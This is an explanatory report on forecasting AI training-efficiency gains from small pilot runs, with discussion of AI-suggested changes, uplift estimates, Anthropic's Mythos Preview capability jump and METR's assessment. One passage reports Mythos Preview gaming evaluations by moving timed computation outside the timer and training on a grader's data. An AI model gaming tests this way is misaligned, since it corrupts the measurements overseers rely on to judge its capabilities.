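Pilot results also depend on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments). If the developer tunes the new recipe carefully and the old one carelessly, the new one will look better than it is. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 training algorithms and traced many claimed speedups to insufficient tuning. With fair tuning, even the best alternatives to the standard algorithm had a multiplier of only 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, less than at smaller sizes. By contrast, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports gains that persist at larger sizes when researchers use a suitable rule to adapt the settings from small models.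 So when a multiplier shrinks with size, the cause may be the change itself or worse tuning of the larger models.

Many researchers distrust scaling laws based on models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) attribute this distrust to poor tuning. (Lourie also led the 2025 study of 46 benchmark tasks.) The team fitted DeepMind's formula to models of 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, checked their choices on models of 67 and 134 million, and kept models of 268 million for the final test. At each size they repeatedly drew random values for seven hyperparameters. The main experiment took 3,494 runs at the four smallest sizes and 320 at the other three. These runs used less compute than their number suggests, since a 4-million-parameter model trains in under an hour on one chip.

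They then repeated the fit as if they had tried fewer settings. With 4 settings per size, no scaling law was visible. With 16, the results were still too noisy to estimate one. With 64, a law appeared clearly but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. In the full experiment, the typical error at 268 million parameters was about 0.0045 bits per character, a measure of loss that doesn't depend on how the developer splits text into tokens.

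Other choices had less influence on whether a law appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable results. But two choices improved precision. Choosing the best settings separately for each length of training halved the squared error on the test models, and gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut it by 98%. Lourie and colleagues call these refinements, but a threshold depends on this kind of precision.

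Tuning matters most for the smallest models because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of getting at least one result that close at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. If the smallest models are badly tuned and the larger ones are tuned almost as well as possible, the curve through them falls too steeply and the forecast for the large model is too optimistic.

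The researchers also estimated how many independent combinations of hyperparameters still affect the loss near its best value. They write this number as γ and found that it fell to one as models grew. If random variation between runs is negligible, the gap between the best of *M* random runs and the true optimum shrinks in proportion to

$$M^{-2/\gamma}$$

In one example, tuning reaches a certain quality after 100 runs when γ = 2. The same quality takes about 14 runs when γ = 1 and about 858 when γ = 3. A developer should therefore do many runs on small models and only a few on large ones.

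Good tuning doesn't make a long extrapolation safe, however. Lourie and colleagues drew several independent samples, each with 128 runs at the four smallest sizes, and fitted a curve to each. The curves agreed near the data and then spread apart. Far from the data, the forecast depends mostly on the estimated floor, which results from small models hardly constrain.

In a simplified case where the scaling law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, an error in the largest pilot model distorts the forecast more as the planned model gets larger. With four evenly spaced pilot sizes and a forecast one step beyond them, the error passes into the forecast in full. If the pilots stop at 34 million parameters and the planned model has 70 billion, which is 11 doublings away, a 1% error in the largest pilot becomes an error of about 4% in the forecast. For Chinchilla, that would be more than three times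 the 0.024 by which doubling compute lowers the loss.

### Where to put the normalization layers

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on where to place a model's normalization layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers inside the model so that they don't grow out of control. The original transformer, the architecture behind most language models, placed them after each block of processing (post-norm). Later researchers moved them in front of each block (pre-norm), which made training more stable, especially in deep models.

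The researchers ran 128 settings for pre-norm at each of three sizes: 4, 34 and 134 million parameters. Post-norm was harder to tune, so they ran 511, 512 and 128 settings at those sizes. They fitted curves to the results from the two smaller sizes and tested them on the largest. The whole comparison used about as much compute as four or five runs at 1 billion parameters.

Instead of relying on the extrapolated loss alone, they checked four things:

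- **Had they tuned both designs thoroughly?** Both showed the statistical pattern expected near the best settings, but for post-norm it held over a smaller range.
- **Would tuning get easier with size?** It clearly did for pre-norm and only slightly for post-norm, where many settings kept leading to the same mediocre result.
- **Did equal loss still mean equal ability?** On the benchmarks that such small models can partly solve, both designs followed the same trend.
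- **Did scaling laws appear?** The pre-norm law predicted the largest model very well, and the post-norm law did so moderately well.

Pre-norm also had lower loss across the sizes tested. For larger sizes, the curves predict that pre-norm stays ahead if both designs have the same loss floor, but that post-norm eventually overtakes it if each has its own. The researchers chose pre-norm because it was easier to tune and did better where the curves were most reliable.

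This was the right answer by today's standards, and the experiment took little compute. But the researchers knew the answer beforehand, which makes it easier to judge which evidence to trust. They also only had to choose between two designs. A regulator who asked how much more efficient pre-norm would be at 70 billion parameters would get opposite answers depending on whether the two designs shared a floor or had separate ones.

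The method is also less useful when an AI suggests changing the training data, because it compares designs by their loss, and a change of data can alter how loss relates to ability. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend it for changes to the model and say that small experiments have limited power to predict the effects of new data.

### Ranking options and predicting the size of a gain

Small models can still help a developer choose between data sets, because the developer only needs to know which one is better. Suppose a model would score 62% if trained on data set A and 60% if trained on B. Pilot runs that predict 52% and 50% rank the two correctly, even though both forecasts are 10 points too low. The same pilots would be unreliable for checking whether the gain over the previous model exceeds a threshold, because they would understate that gain by 10 points.

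Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data sets. Because they trained the 1-billion-parameter model on every data set, they could see how each alternative choice would have turned out, which ordinary model development never reveals. Ranking the data sets with 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two would be better for the 1-billion-parameter model in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods based on scaling laws did no better for the same compute. Even at 1 billion parameters, scores for some data sets varied between random seeds with a standard deviation of as much as 2 points, so some pairs are nearly ties.

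Rankings from pilots can be fragile too. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a well-known data set with a version from which they had removed more duplicates. Slightly raising the learning rate reversed which one looked better. They propose training the small models at a tiny fraction of the usual learning rate. Across 23 data sets, this raised the rank correlation with carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter models above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. No developer would train a real model at such a low rate, so these pilots can rank data sets almost perfectly without estimating the planned run's loss or how much a change would improve it.

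The rankings that take the least compute so far come from Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They give a small model a written solution, one token at a time, and record how well it predicts each next token. Even a model that could never solve the problem may assign a high probability to a sensible next step. They combined 10 measures of prediction quality with 8 ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 proxy metrics. The best one for choosing data was the share of tokens that appeared among the model's five most likely predictions, with common tokens counting for more.

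On the 25 data sets from *DataDecide*, this metric ranked over 85% of pairs correctly with about one hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter model. At 85% accuracy, 45 of the 300 pairs are ranked incorrectly. Ranking the small models by their benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much compute to reach the same accuracy. However, the researchers selected this metric as the best of 80 after seeing the results, and the 1-billion-parameter target model was itself small and was tested on multiple-choice questions.

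Patel and colleagues also used combinations of the metrics to rank 18 finished models on hard reasoning tests, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss on web text. In another test, they used the metrics from the early part of one model's training to forecast its scores on ten benchmarks after about 18 times as much training. The typical error was 2.4 points, less than half the error of forecasts from loss or compute. But the recipe stayed the same throughout that run, so the result doesn't show that the metrics can predict the gain from a new recipe.

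### What a pilot report would have to contain

A regulator who receives only a multiplier and a forecast cannot tell careful pilots from careless or selective ones, so the report would have to contain at least the following.

| Item | What the developer reports | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The change | The exact difference between the two recipes, and whether an AI system proposed it | The pilots must test the recipe that the large run will use |
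| Runs made | Size, tokens, compute and final loss of every run with either recipe | Leaving out a few sizes can bend the curve |
| Tuning effort | Range searched for each hyperparameter, and settings tried per size and recipe | Uneven tuning can create a false gain |
| Error bars | Variation between seeds, and the range of multipliers from all curves that fit about equally well | A single best fit hides the uncertainty about the floor |
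| Failed runs | Number, settings and cause, along with any results left out of the fit | A developer could label a bad result a failure, and instability may return at full size |
| Forecast | Predicted loss and scores for the planned run, dated before it starts | The finished model can then confirm or refute it |

*Small-Scale Experiments* nearly meets this standard for runs and tuning. Lourie and colleagues list the number of settings tried at each size, the range for every hyperparameter and the handful of failed runs. They also disclose that they discarded the two shortest training lengths because this improved the fit on their validation models. But they used the same seeds throughout, so their results don't show how much the loss varies by chance. Karypis and colleagues report this variation for two of their five sizes, as well as the range of multipliers under different floors.

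The range matters more to a regulator than the best estimate does, because unless the whole range lies on one side of the limit, pilots don't settle whether a run would comply.

The regulator could also have an outside laboratory repeat a random selection of the smallest runs, which need little compute, with both recipes and compare the losses with those in the report. The laboratory would need access to the developer's code and data, which companies guard closely. Finding runs that the developer left out is harder, and would probably require comparing the reported compute with the machines' usage records.

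## How predictable the gains from AI-suggested changes are

A pilot run works the same way whether a person or an AI system proposed the change it tests, but AI systems search for changes differently from people. An AI agent working on its own can test hundreds of changes over a weekend, keep dozens of small ones and go on searching until the large run starts. Because the agent tests so many changes, luck accounts for more of the best results. Because it keeps searching, the final recipe may contain changes that nobody had found when the developer made its forecast.

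### Luck in the best of many runs

When an agent tries many changes and keeps the best result, the winner is usually a little lucky, so its measured gain is too large. Suppose an agent tests 200 changes on a small model, with one run each, and none of them has any effect. The final losses still differ because each run has its own random seed. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.005, the lowest of the 200 losses will on average be about 2.75 standard deviations below the baseline, or 0.014. If doubling the pilot's compute lowers its loss by 0.05, that looks like a compute multiplier of

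$$2^{0.014/0.05} \approx 1.2$$

The developer would expect a 1.2-fold efficiency gain from a change that does nothing.

The error grows only slowly with the number of changes tried. The best of 10 useless changes would appear to lower the loss by 0.008, and the best of 10,000 by 0.019. The error grows much faster if the agent keeps many winners and adds up their gains. The best 20 of the 200 useless changes would beat the baseline by about 0.009 each, or 0.17 in total, which looks like an 11-fold gain.

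The developer can correct this by training the winning recipe again with, say, five new seeds and leaving the original run out of the average. A useless change will then usually show a multiplier between 0.94 and 1.06. Including the original run would leave a sixth of the error in the average. If a change has a real effect, its measured gain shrinks but doesn't disappear. If the true effects of the 200 changes centre on zero and vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's apparent gain is real.

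The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible, gives an idea of how large these searches are. In a version where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps, two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). The best result took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990. A gain that small from that many runs needs retesting before anyone relies on it, and a later ranking by Prime Intellect lists only validated results.

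Outsiders rarely learn how many attempts failed. METR (2026) studied 77 records in the main speedrun and found four that credited an AI agent alongside a person, with no information about failed attempts. A separate METR note (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to such problems favour successes. Human records favour successes too. The most active human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder, a news site. For a regulator, the number of changes an agent tried is therefore as important as the size of the gain it reports.

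### Gains that change with scale

Rerunning experiments at the same model size rules out luck, but the agent may still have picked changes that help only small models. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, ran the best-known public test of this. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes how he let an AI coding agent run about 700 experiments on a small language model in two days. The agent found 20 changes that helped. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now* (2026), the changes also worked on a model with twice as many layers, where together they cut the training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

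Luck in the small runs can't explain that result, because it would not have helped the larger model. But the 20 changes together gave a multiplier of only 1.12, an average of about 0.6% each. Reflection AI treats any difference under 5% as noise, so a developer whose pilot runs were only that precise could not have forecast the total by measuring each change separately.

The gain also depended on the recipe Karpathy started with. A commenter on Hacker News objected that ordinary automated tuning would have found most of the changes faster. If so, the 11% saving mainly shows how much Karpathy's settings could still be improved. Another developer's recipe might have much less room for improvement, or more, so a gain measured on one recipe is a poor forecast for another.

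Anthropic has published a less encouraging case, in which its agents worked on a safety problem, whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

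Some methods help more as models get larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by MIT researchers, compares the transformer with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the curves to the compute of large models in 2023, the paper estimates a 352-fold efficiency gain from switching to transformers. This is a very long extrapolation, since the models tested had at most 29 million parameters.

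By one estimate, better methods made training about 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from two changes that help more at larger scales: the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's balance between model size and data. If the estimate is roughly right, small experiments understated the value of the changes that mattered most.

A small difference in slope is enough to cause this. Suppose the part of the loss above the floor falls in proportion to $C^{-a}$ with the old method and $C^{-b}$ with the new one, where *C* is training compute. The compute multiplier then changes with scale:

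$$\text{compute multiplier} \propto C^{\,b/a-1}$$

If *b* is 10% larger than *a*, the multiplier rises by 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a change that makes no difference in the largest pilot would give a multiplier of 3.2 in a run with 100,000 times as much compute. If the pilots show only that *b* is between 5% and 15% larger, the forecast for that run ranges from 1.8 to 5.6.

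In a pilot with a tenth of the compute of the largest pilot, the same change would appear harmful, with a multiplier of 0.79. An agent that keeps only changes that help small models would discard it. Automated searches that use little compute will therefore probably miss many changes of this kind. These changes will become a more likely source of surprise as developers let agents experiment on larger models.

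Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a serious constraint. Its benefit became clear only as models grew. Layer normalization, by contrast, already helped the much smaller networks of 2016. Greater scale can also make a change harmful. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites evidence that filtering training data helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

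Scale also complicates any rule that uses effective compute, which counts efficiency gains since a reference date. The MIT researchers consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, while their efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2. A threshold that kept an old method as its reference could therefore count a developer's move to bigger models as rapid algorithmic progress.

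If the best ideas work only in large models, AI researchers might also run short of discoveries unless training runs keep growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this possibility seriously but counts METR's claim of "no foreseeable bottlenecks" as evidence against it. Lorica notes that METR's claim covers only the next year. Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind it. The claim is some reason to expect discoveries to continue, but it isn't evidence that small pilots will show how much each discovery is worth at full scale.

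### How separate gains combine

Small changes can add up to a large gain. In a study of the speedrun, METR classified every record by how original its idea was. Training time fell 31-fold in under two years, and shallow or moderately original ideas account for about 21-fold of that. Many were as simple as adopting a new software library or changing a setting.

Multiplying the gains of separate changes usually overstates what they achieve together. The MIT researchers measured the transformer and several later improvements one at a time. The product of the gains was 21.7x, but all the changes together gave only 7.9x, about two thirds of the expected gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same proportion held for 20 changes worth 3% each, the total would be about 1.5x instead of 1.8x. A developer could be above or below a threshold depending on which figure it used.

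Changes can also reinforce each other. Station, an AI agent system made by Dualverse AI, found that the speedrun's compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months. Changing that setting would have had no effect during that time, but might have improved the model once the bug was fixed.

Twenty changes can be combined in more than a million ways, but the developer needs to forecast only the combination it will use in the large run. It can test that combination at several model sizes without working out how the changes interact. This works only if the recipe then stays fixed, because if agents keep adding changes after the last pilot, the forecast will be for a different model from the one trained.

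Interactions cause a further problem for rules that limit only the part of a gain due to AI. Suppose a human researcher's change and an AI-suggested one fix the same weakness, so that each alone gives a multiplier of 1.2 and both together give no more. Removing either change while keeping the other leaves the gain unchanged, so one could say that AI contributed nothing, but the same reasoning would apply to the human. The rule would have to specify how to divide the credit, because measurements can't determine it.

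Speedups to training code are easier to forecast because the faster code performs the same computation and produces the same model sooner. When Anthropic releases a model, it has that model speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

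The 52-fold figure does not mean that Anthropic's large runs will get 52 times faster. A skilled person could make the test code four times faster within a working day, so it was probably far from fully optimised. In a large system, each improvement also affects only part of the work. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve agent had sped up an important piece of code for its Gemini models by 23%. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which suggests that the code had accounted for only about a twentieth of that time. A developer can measure the real saving by timing a short stretch of training on the full system, then use the old scaling law with the extra compute that the faster code frees up.

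### Gains in post-training

Pretraining pilots give no information about gains from reinforcement learning and other post-training, which can be large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost much more to run.

A developer could also pilot the post-training on small models, but the results would be a poor guide to its effect on larger ones. Reinforcement learning makes successful attempts more likely, so a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. Given 64 attempts at each problem, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries will solve only about 6% of the problems at least once, while a model that succeeds once in 20 tries will solve about 96%. A new training method might therefore do almost nothing for a small model and a great deal for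 a larger one.

Forethought knows of no work that measures how the benefit of reinforcement learning depends on compute, but thinks the benefit probably grows with scale. It says an experiment would be difficult for two reasons. Post-training comes last, so its effect depends on the data and methods of every earlier stage. It is also probably most valuable for improving performance on tasks unlike the training problems, and there is no generally accepted way to measure that.

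The developer's previous large model is probably a better test subject. If an AI-suggested training method raises that model's coding score by 10 points, the developer has evidence from a model close to the new one in scale. But the new model will start with different abilities, and the old one may have already learned much of what the method teaches, so the forecast needs a wide margin of error. The developer can test the method on the new model itself only after pretraining has used most of the compute.

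### From help for researchers to the pace of progress

Developers can't pilot changes that nobody has found yet, but a threshold for the coming year has to allow for them. It is hard to predict how much an AI search will find. In Prime Intellect's later speedrun tests, Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 3,010 steps in its first 24 hours and 2,726 after nearly nine days. The result depends on the model and how long the developer lets it run, and both can change between a forecast and the start of training.

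Forecasters therefore often start from researcher uplift, meaning how much AI increases the output of a company's researchers, and convert it into a rate of progress. Ryan Greenblatt sets out a simple conversion in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. He defines uplift by asking how much faster all employees would have to work, in meetings as well as at the keyboard, to be equally productive without AI. If that factor is *U* and the normal pace of progress is 1, then

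$$\text{pace} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The fractions reflect Greenblatt's view that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better methods and one third from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The exponent is below 1 because researchers also need compute for experiments. With an uplift of 4, methods improve about 2.15 times as fast as normal and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of overall progress takes an uplift of about 5.3.

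Anthropic reached a very different figure in the system card, or technical report, for Mythos Preview, estimating that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the uplift it observed. Staff had reported a 4-fold gain in productivity, so this implies an uplift of about 40. Greenblatt thinks an uplift of 40 would far more than double progress. In his formula, it would only double progress if the exponent were about 0.25.

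Cotra, whose estimates appeared earlier, works backwards from METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled.

| | Anthropic, on Mythos Preview | Greenblatt | Cotra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of uplift | Staff estimates of their output compared with having no AI | How much faster staff would have to do everything to match it without AI | Much the same as Greenblatt's |
| How much faster methods must improve to double progress | Not published | 2.5 times | 2.5 to 3 times |
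| Exponent for labour | Not published | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Allows for discoveries getting harder | Not published | No | Yes |
| Uplift needed to double progress | About 40 | About 5.3 | 4 to 9 at first, perhaps 10 after some months |

Greenblatt and Cotra disagree less than it appears from their final figures, because Greenblatt describes the pace at a single moment, while Cotra also allows for the easy discoveries running out. Both are unsure how much compute limits research. Greenblatt considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the uplift needed to double progress falls from about 21 to 3.7 across that range.

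Anthropic's figure is further away partly because its staff answered a different question. In a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Greenblatt guessed that uplift in his sense was only about 1.55. Both could be true, because if AI makes coding four times faster and coding takes up half of a researcher's time, the researcher works only 1.6 times as fast overall.

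The estimated pace depends as much on the measure of uplift as on the formula. Anthropic engineers were merging 8 times as much code per day as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, in an argument summarised in METR's *Notes*, inferred from the same figure that individual researchers' uplift was above 2. Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 1.2 for an uplift of 1.55, 1.75 for an uplift of 4 and 2.4 for an uplift of 8. A company could therefore report a pace far below a doubling or well above it just by changing how it measures uplift.

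Staff surveys are also weak evidence by themselves. Reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and wording of a survey about model use, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 by November. If accurate, that figure suggests Anthropic's spring estimate was too high, since progress had apparently doubled with an uplift far below 40. It also suggests that Greenblatt's formula somewhat overestimates the pace of progress, since the formula gives a pace of nearly 3 for an uplift of 12.

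### The record of forecasts

Recent outside forecasts underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team didn't expect a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the increase to AI.

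Anthropic's own estimate was closer than the outside forecasts. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic had an easier task, because it was estimating the present rather than forecasting, and it had internal data that outsiders lacked. A regulator who relied on the outside forecasts would have expected too small a speedup, but the people with the best information have a commercial interest in the answer.

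These few forecasts cover a single period of unusually fast progress, so their errors are not independent. If progress slows over the next two years, the same forecasters might overestimate it. Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would be hard to justify on this record.

In August 2026, however, METR used public data to check whether people and AI systems together were making discoveries faster than before January. Discoveries of security flaws had clearly accelerated. The number found in cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. But METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records of optimisation, including the speedrun, an image-recognition contest, a chess program and commercial software for planning problems.

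METR called this a puzzle, because by then AI companies had announced many successes. In January, for example, researchers reported that a simple AI method had improved the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, at trivial cost. Forecasts of the overall pace based on such announcements would not have matched the public record.

But the seven records are limited evidence about AI training. Only the speedrun and the image contest include results found with language models. No one had set a new record for the text-compression prize since 2023, and the planning software is released once a year. Most importantly, companies may keep their best discoveries secret. METR raised that possibility in August, and its assessment of Anthropic three months later makes it more plausible. Progress at Anthropic may also have come from better data and reinforcement learning, which none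 of these contests measure.

### Which gains a developer can foresee

How well a developer can predict a gain depends mostly on when it finalizes the training recipe. Once the search for changes has ended, the developer can measure the speedup from faster code directly and forecast the gain from an ordinary pretraining change by rerunning the whole recipe at several pilot sizes. The forecast is no less accurate if an AI system proposed the entire recipe. If the gain keeps growing from one pilot size to the next, the developer can see that a surprise is possible but may not know whether the gain at full size will be 2-fold or 5-fold.

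Post-training gains are harder to predict, and they matter a lot for a gain threshold because they can raise test scores so much. Trials on the previous large model give at best a rough idea of how large these gains will be.

Nobody can yet forecast the individual discoveries that AI systems will make, only the overall pace of discovery. The plausible conversions differ enough to put the same company above or below a doubling. A forecast made a year ahead mostly concerns discoveries that haven't been made yet, while one made the week before training, with the recipe frozen, mainly concerns changes that the developer has already tested.

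## Finding a jump after the model has been trained

Once a model has been trained, its developer can test it and place it on a capability index. To see whether progress has sped up, the developer fits one trend line to the models before a chosen date and another to the models since, then divides the new slope by the old one. A ratio of 2 means progress is twice as fast, but the developer still has to find the cause.

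### From test scores to a slope ratio

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, describes the procedure. The first step is to check the scores, because a capable model may score well without doing the task. In a test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed part. In a forecasting test, it found the data that the grader used and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check every top score. Scores can also be too low. A software bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could take in at once, so Anthropic retested Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model.

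Anthropic places a model on AECI, its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by combining results from about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the internal and the public data, so the link between the two is weak, and AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. Anthropic estimates the error in each score by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks.

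It then plots the scores against time, keeping only models that beat all its earlier ones. It picks one model as the breakpoint, fits a straight line on each side, and calculates

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points per year before it}}$$

The choice of breakpoint can change the result a lot. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, and each one gains 5 points (15 a year) until the latest gains 11. If the breakpoint is the model just before the latest, the new slope is 33 points a year, and its ratio to the old slope is 2.2. Moving the breakpoint back one model lowers the new slope to 24 and the ratio to 1.6. Moving it back one more lowers the ratio to 1.4. A late breakpoint shows a real change sooner, but the new slope may then depend on only two models.

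Anthropic tries a breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest. It also refits the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looked like a break in the trend at the time. This check is sensible because people easily see a change of direction at the end of any noisy line.

The result can also depend on which models are included. Epoch AI tested for acceleration using four ways of selecting data, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases. One method carries the best score forward from day to day, which can make more frequent releases look like faster progress. Another avoids this by drawing a line from each record to the next. Epoch AI's main conclusions held under all four methods. Anthropic is less able to run such checks because its own trend contains so few models.

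### The Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic's models had followed a steady trend on AECI until Mythos Preview scored well above it. The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.28 times the slope before it, depending on where the breakpoint was placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives the slopes behind these ratios. The lowest ratio comes from placing the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, where the pace rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. The highest comes from a rise from 15.7 to 67.4. At that rate, two months add about 11 points, which would take more than eight months at the earlier pace.

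A doubling lies inside that range, so the measurement alone couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. The company decided that it had not, and the system card gives four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its progress:

1. Staff who worked on the advances behind the jump said in interviews that they had made them without much help from the AI models of the time.
2. The jump reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution came from older models.
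3. Staff were more productive with the new model, but by Anthropic's estimate not nearly enough to double overall progress.
4. Staff had credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions in its first weeks of use, and each turned out to be smaller than they had thought, or different in kind.

The interviews are the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits that they are also the hardest to substantiate in public because the details are commercially sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. Interviews are a reasonable way to find out who had an important idea, but they are worse for detecting help spread thinly over many people, such as faster coding that let each researcher try a few more ideas.

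The second reason matters for deciding whether Mythos Preview is dangerous, but it matters little for a gain threshold. A doubling in the pace of research would be just as real if older models had caused it. Anthropic acknowledges a selection effect in the fourth reason, because it followed up only claims that the model had done something impressive. It did not look for contributions that staff had overlooked.

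Anthropic based its verdict mainly on the judgment of its Responsible Scaling Officer, not on the index. After talking to staff and watching them work, the officer judged that the model was far from able to replace senior researchers. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in its verdict than it had been for any previous model.

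Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, returned to the earlier trend. Anthropic fitted a line to eight of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above this line, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error. This fits a single jump better than a lasting change in the rate of progress. But the Mythos models are a separate, larger family, and Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7.

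Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the slope ratio, because Anthropic counts only models that set a record and Opus 4.7 did not beat Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.8 had no effect in May either, because Anthropic placed it behind Mythos Preview too. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, new models would take about five months to close a gap of 5.8 points. Until then, the official trend would show the jump but not the return to normal progress after it.

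### How long a doubling takes to show

If the rate of progress suddenly doubled from 15.5 to 31 points a year, a model finished two months later would be only 2.6 points above the old trend, and one finished after six months would be 7.8 points above it. The table shows what an analyst can learn from a single new model whose score has a standard error of 2 points. It assumes that the analyst knows the old trend and the date of the change exactly.

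| Months since progress doubled | Points above the old trend | 95% range for the slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| 6 | 7.8 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 12 | 15.5 | 1.7 to 2.3 |

After two months, the result is compatible with anything from a slowdown to a tripling. After six months, the analyst can be fairly sure that progress has sped up, but not that it has doubled. Even a year isn't enough to confirm a doubling, because the true ratio is exactly at the threshold and half of all measurements will fall below it. Larger changes can be detected sooner. One model finished about three months after a tripling would typically put the whole range above 2, while a ratio of 2.2 would take 15 months.

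Real measurements are less precise than this because the old trend and the date of the change are also uncertain. One model's score isn't enough to distinguish a faster pace from a one-time jump. The 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview exceeded the old line could equally have come from about five months of progress at twice the old rate. Testing more models helps, but less than it would if their errors were independent, because a flaw in the shared benchmarks affects all their scores.

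Research also takes time to reach a finished model. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong commenter guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months longer to show up in scores than better post-training methods. So if AI systems start making researchers twice as productive in January, the first model that reflects it may not appear until summer, and the analyst's wait begins only then.

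### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had better evidence when it examined Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, because it could include models the public had never seen. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that donations fund METR and that it has had similar arrangements with other AI companies.

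METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment because it puts models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones. However, Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so its benchmark scores for them came from Anthropic.

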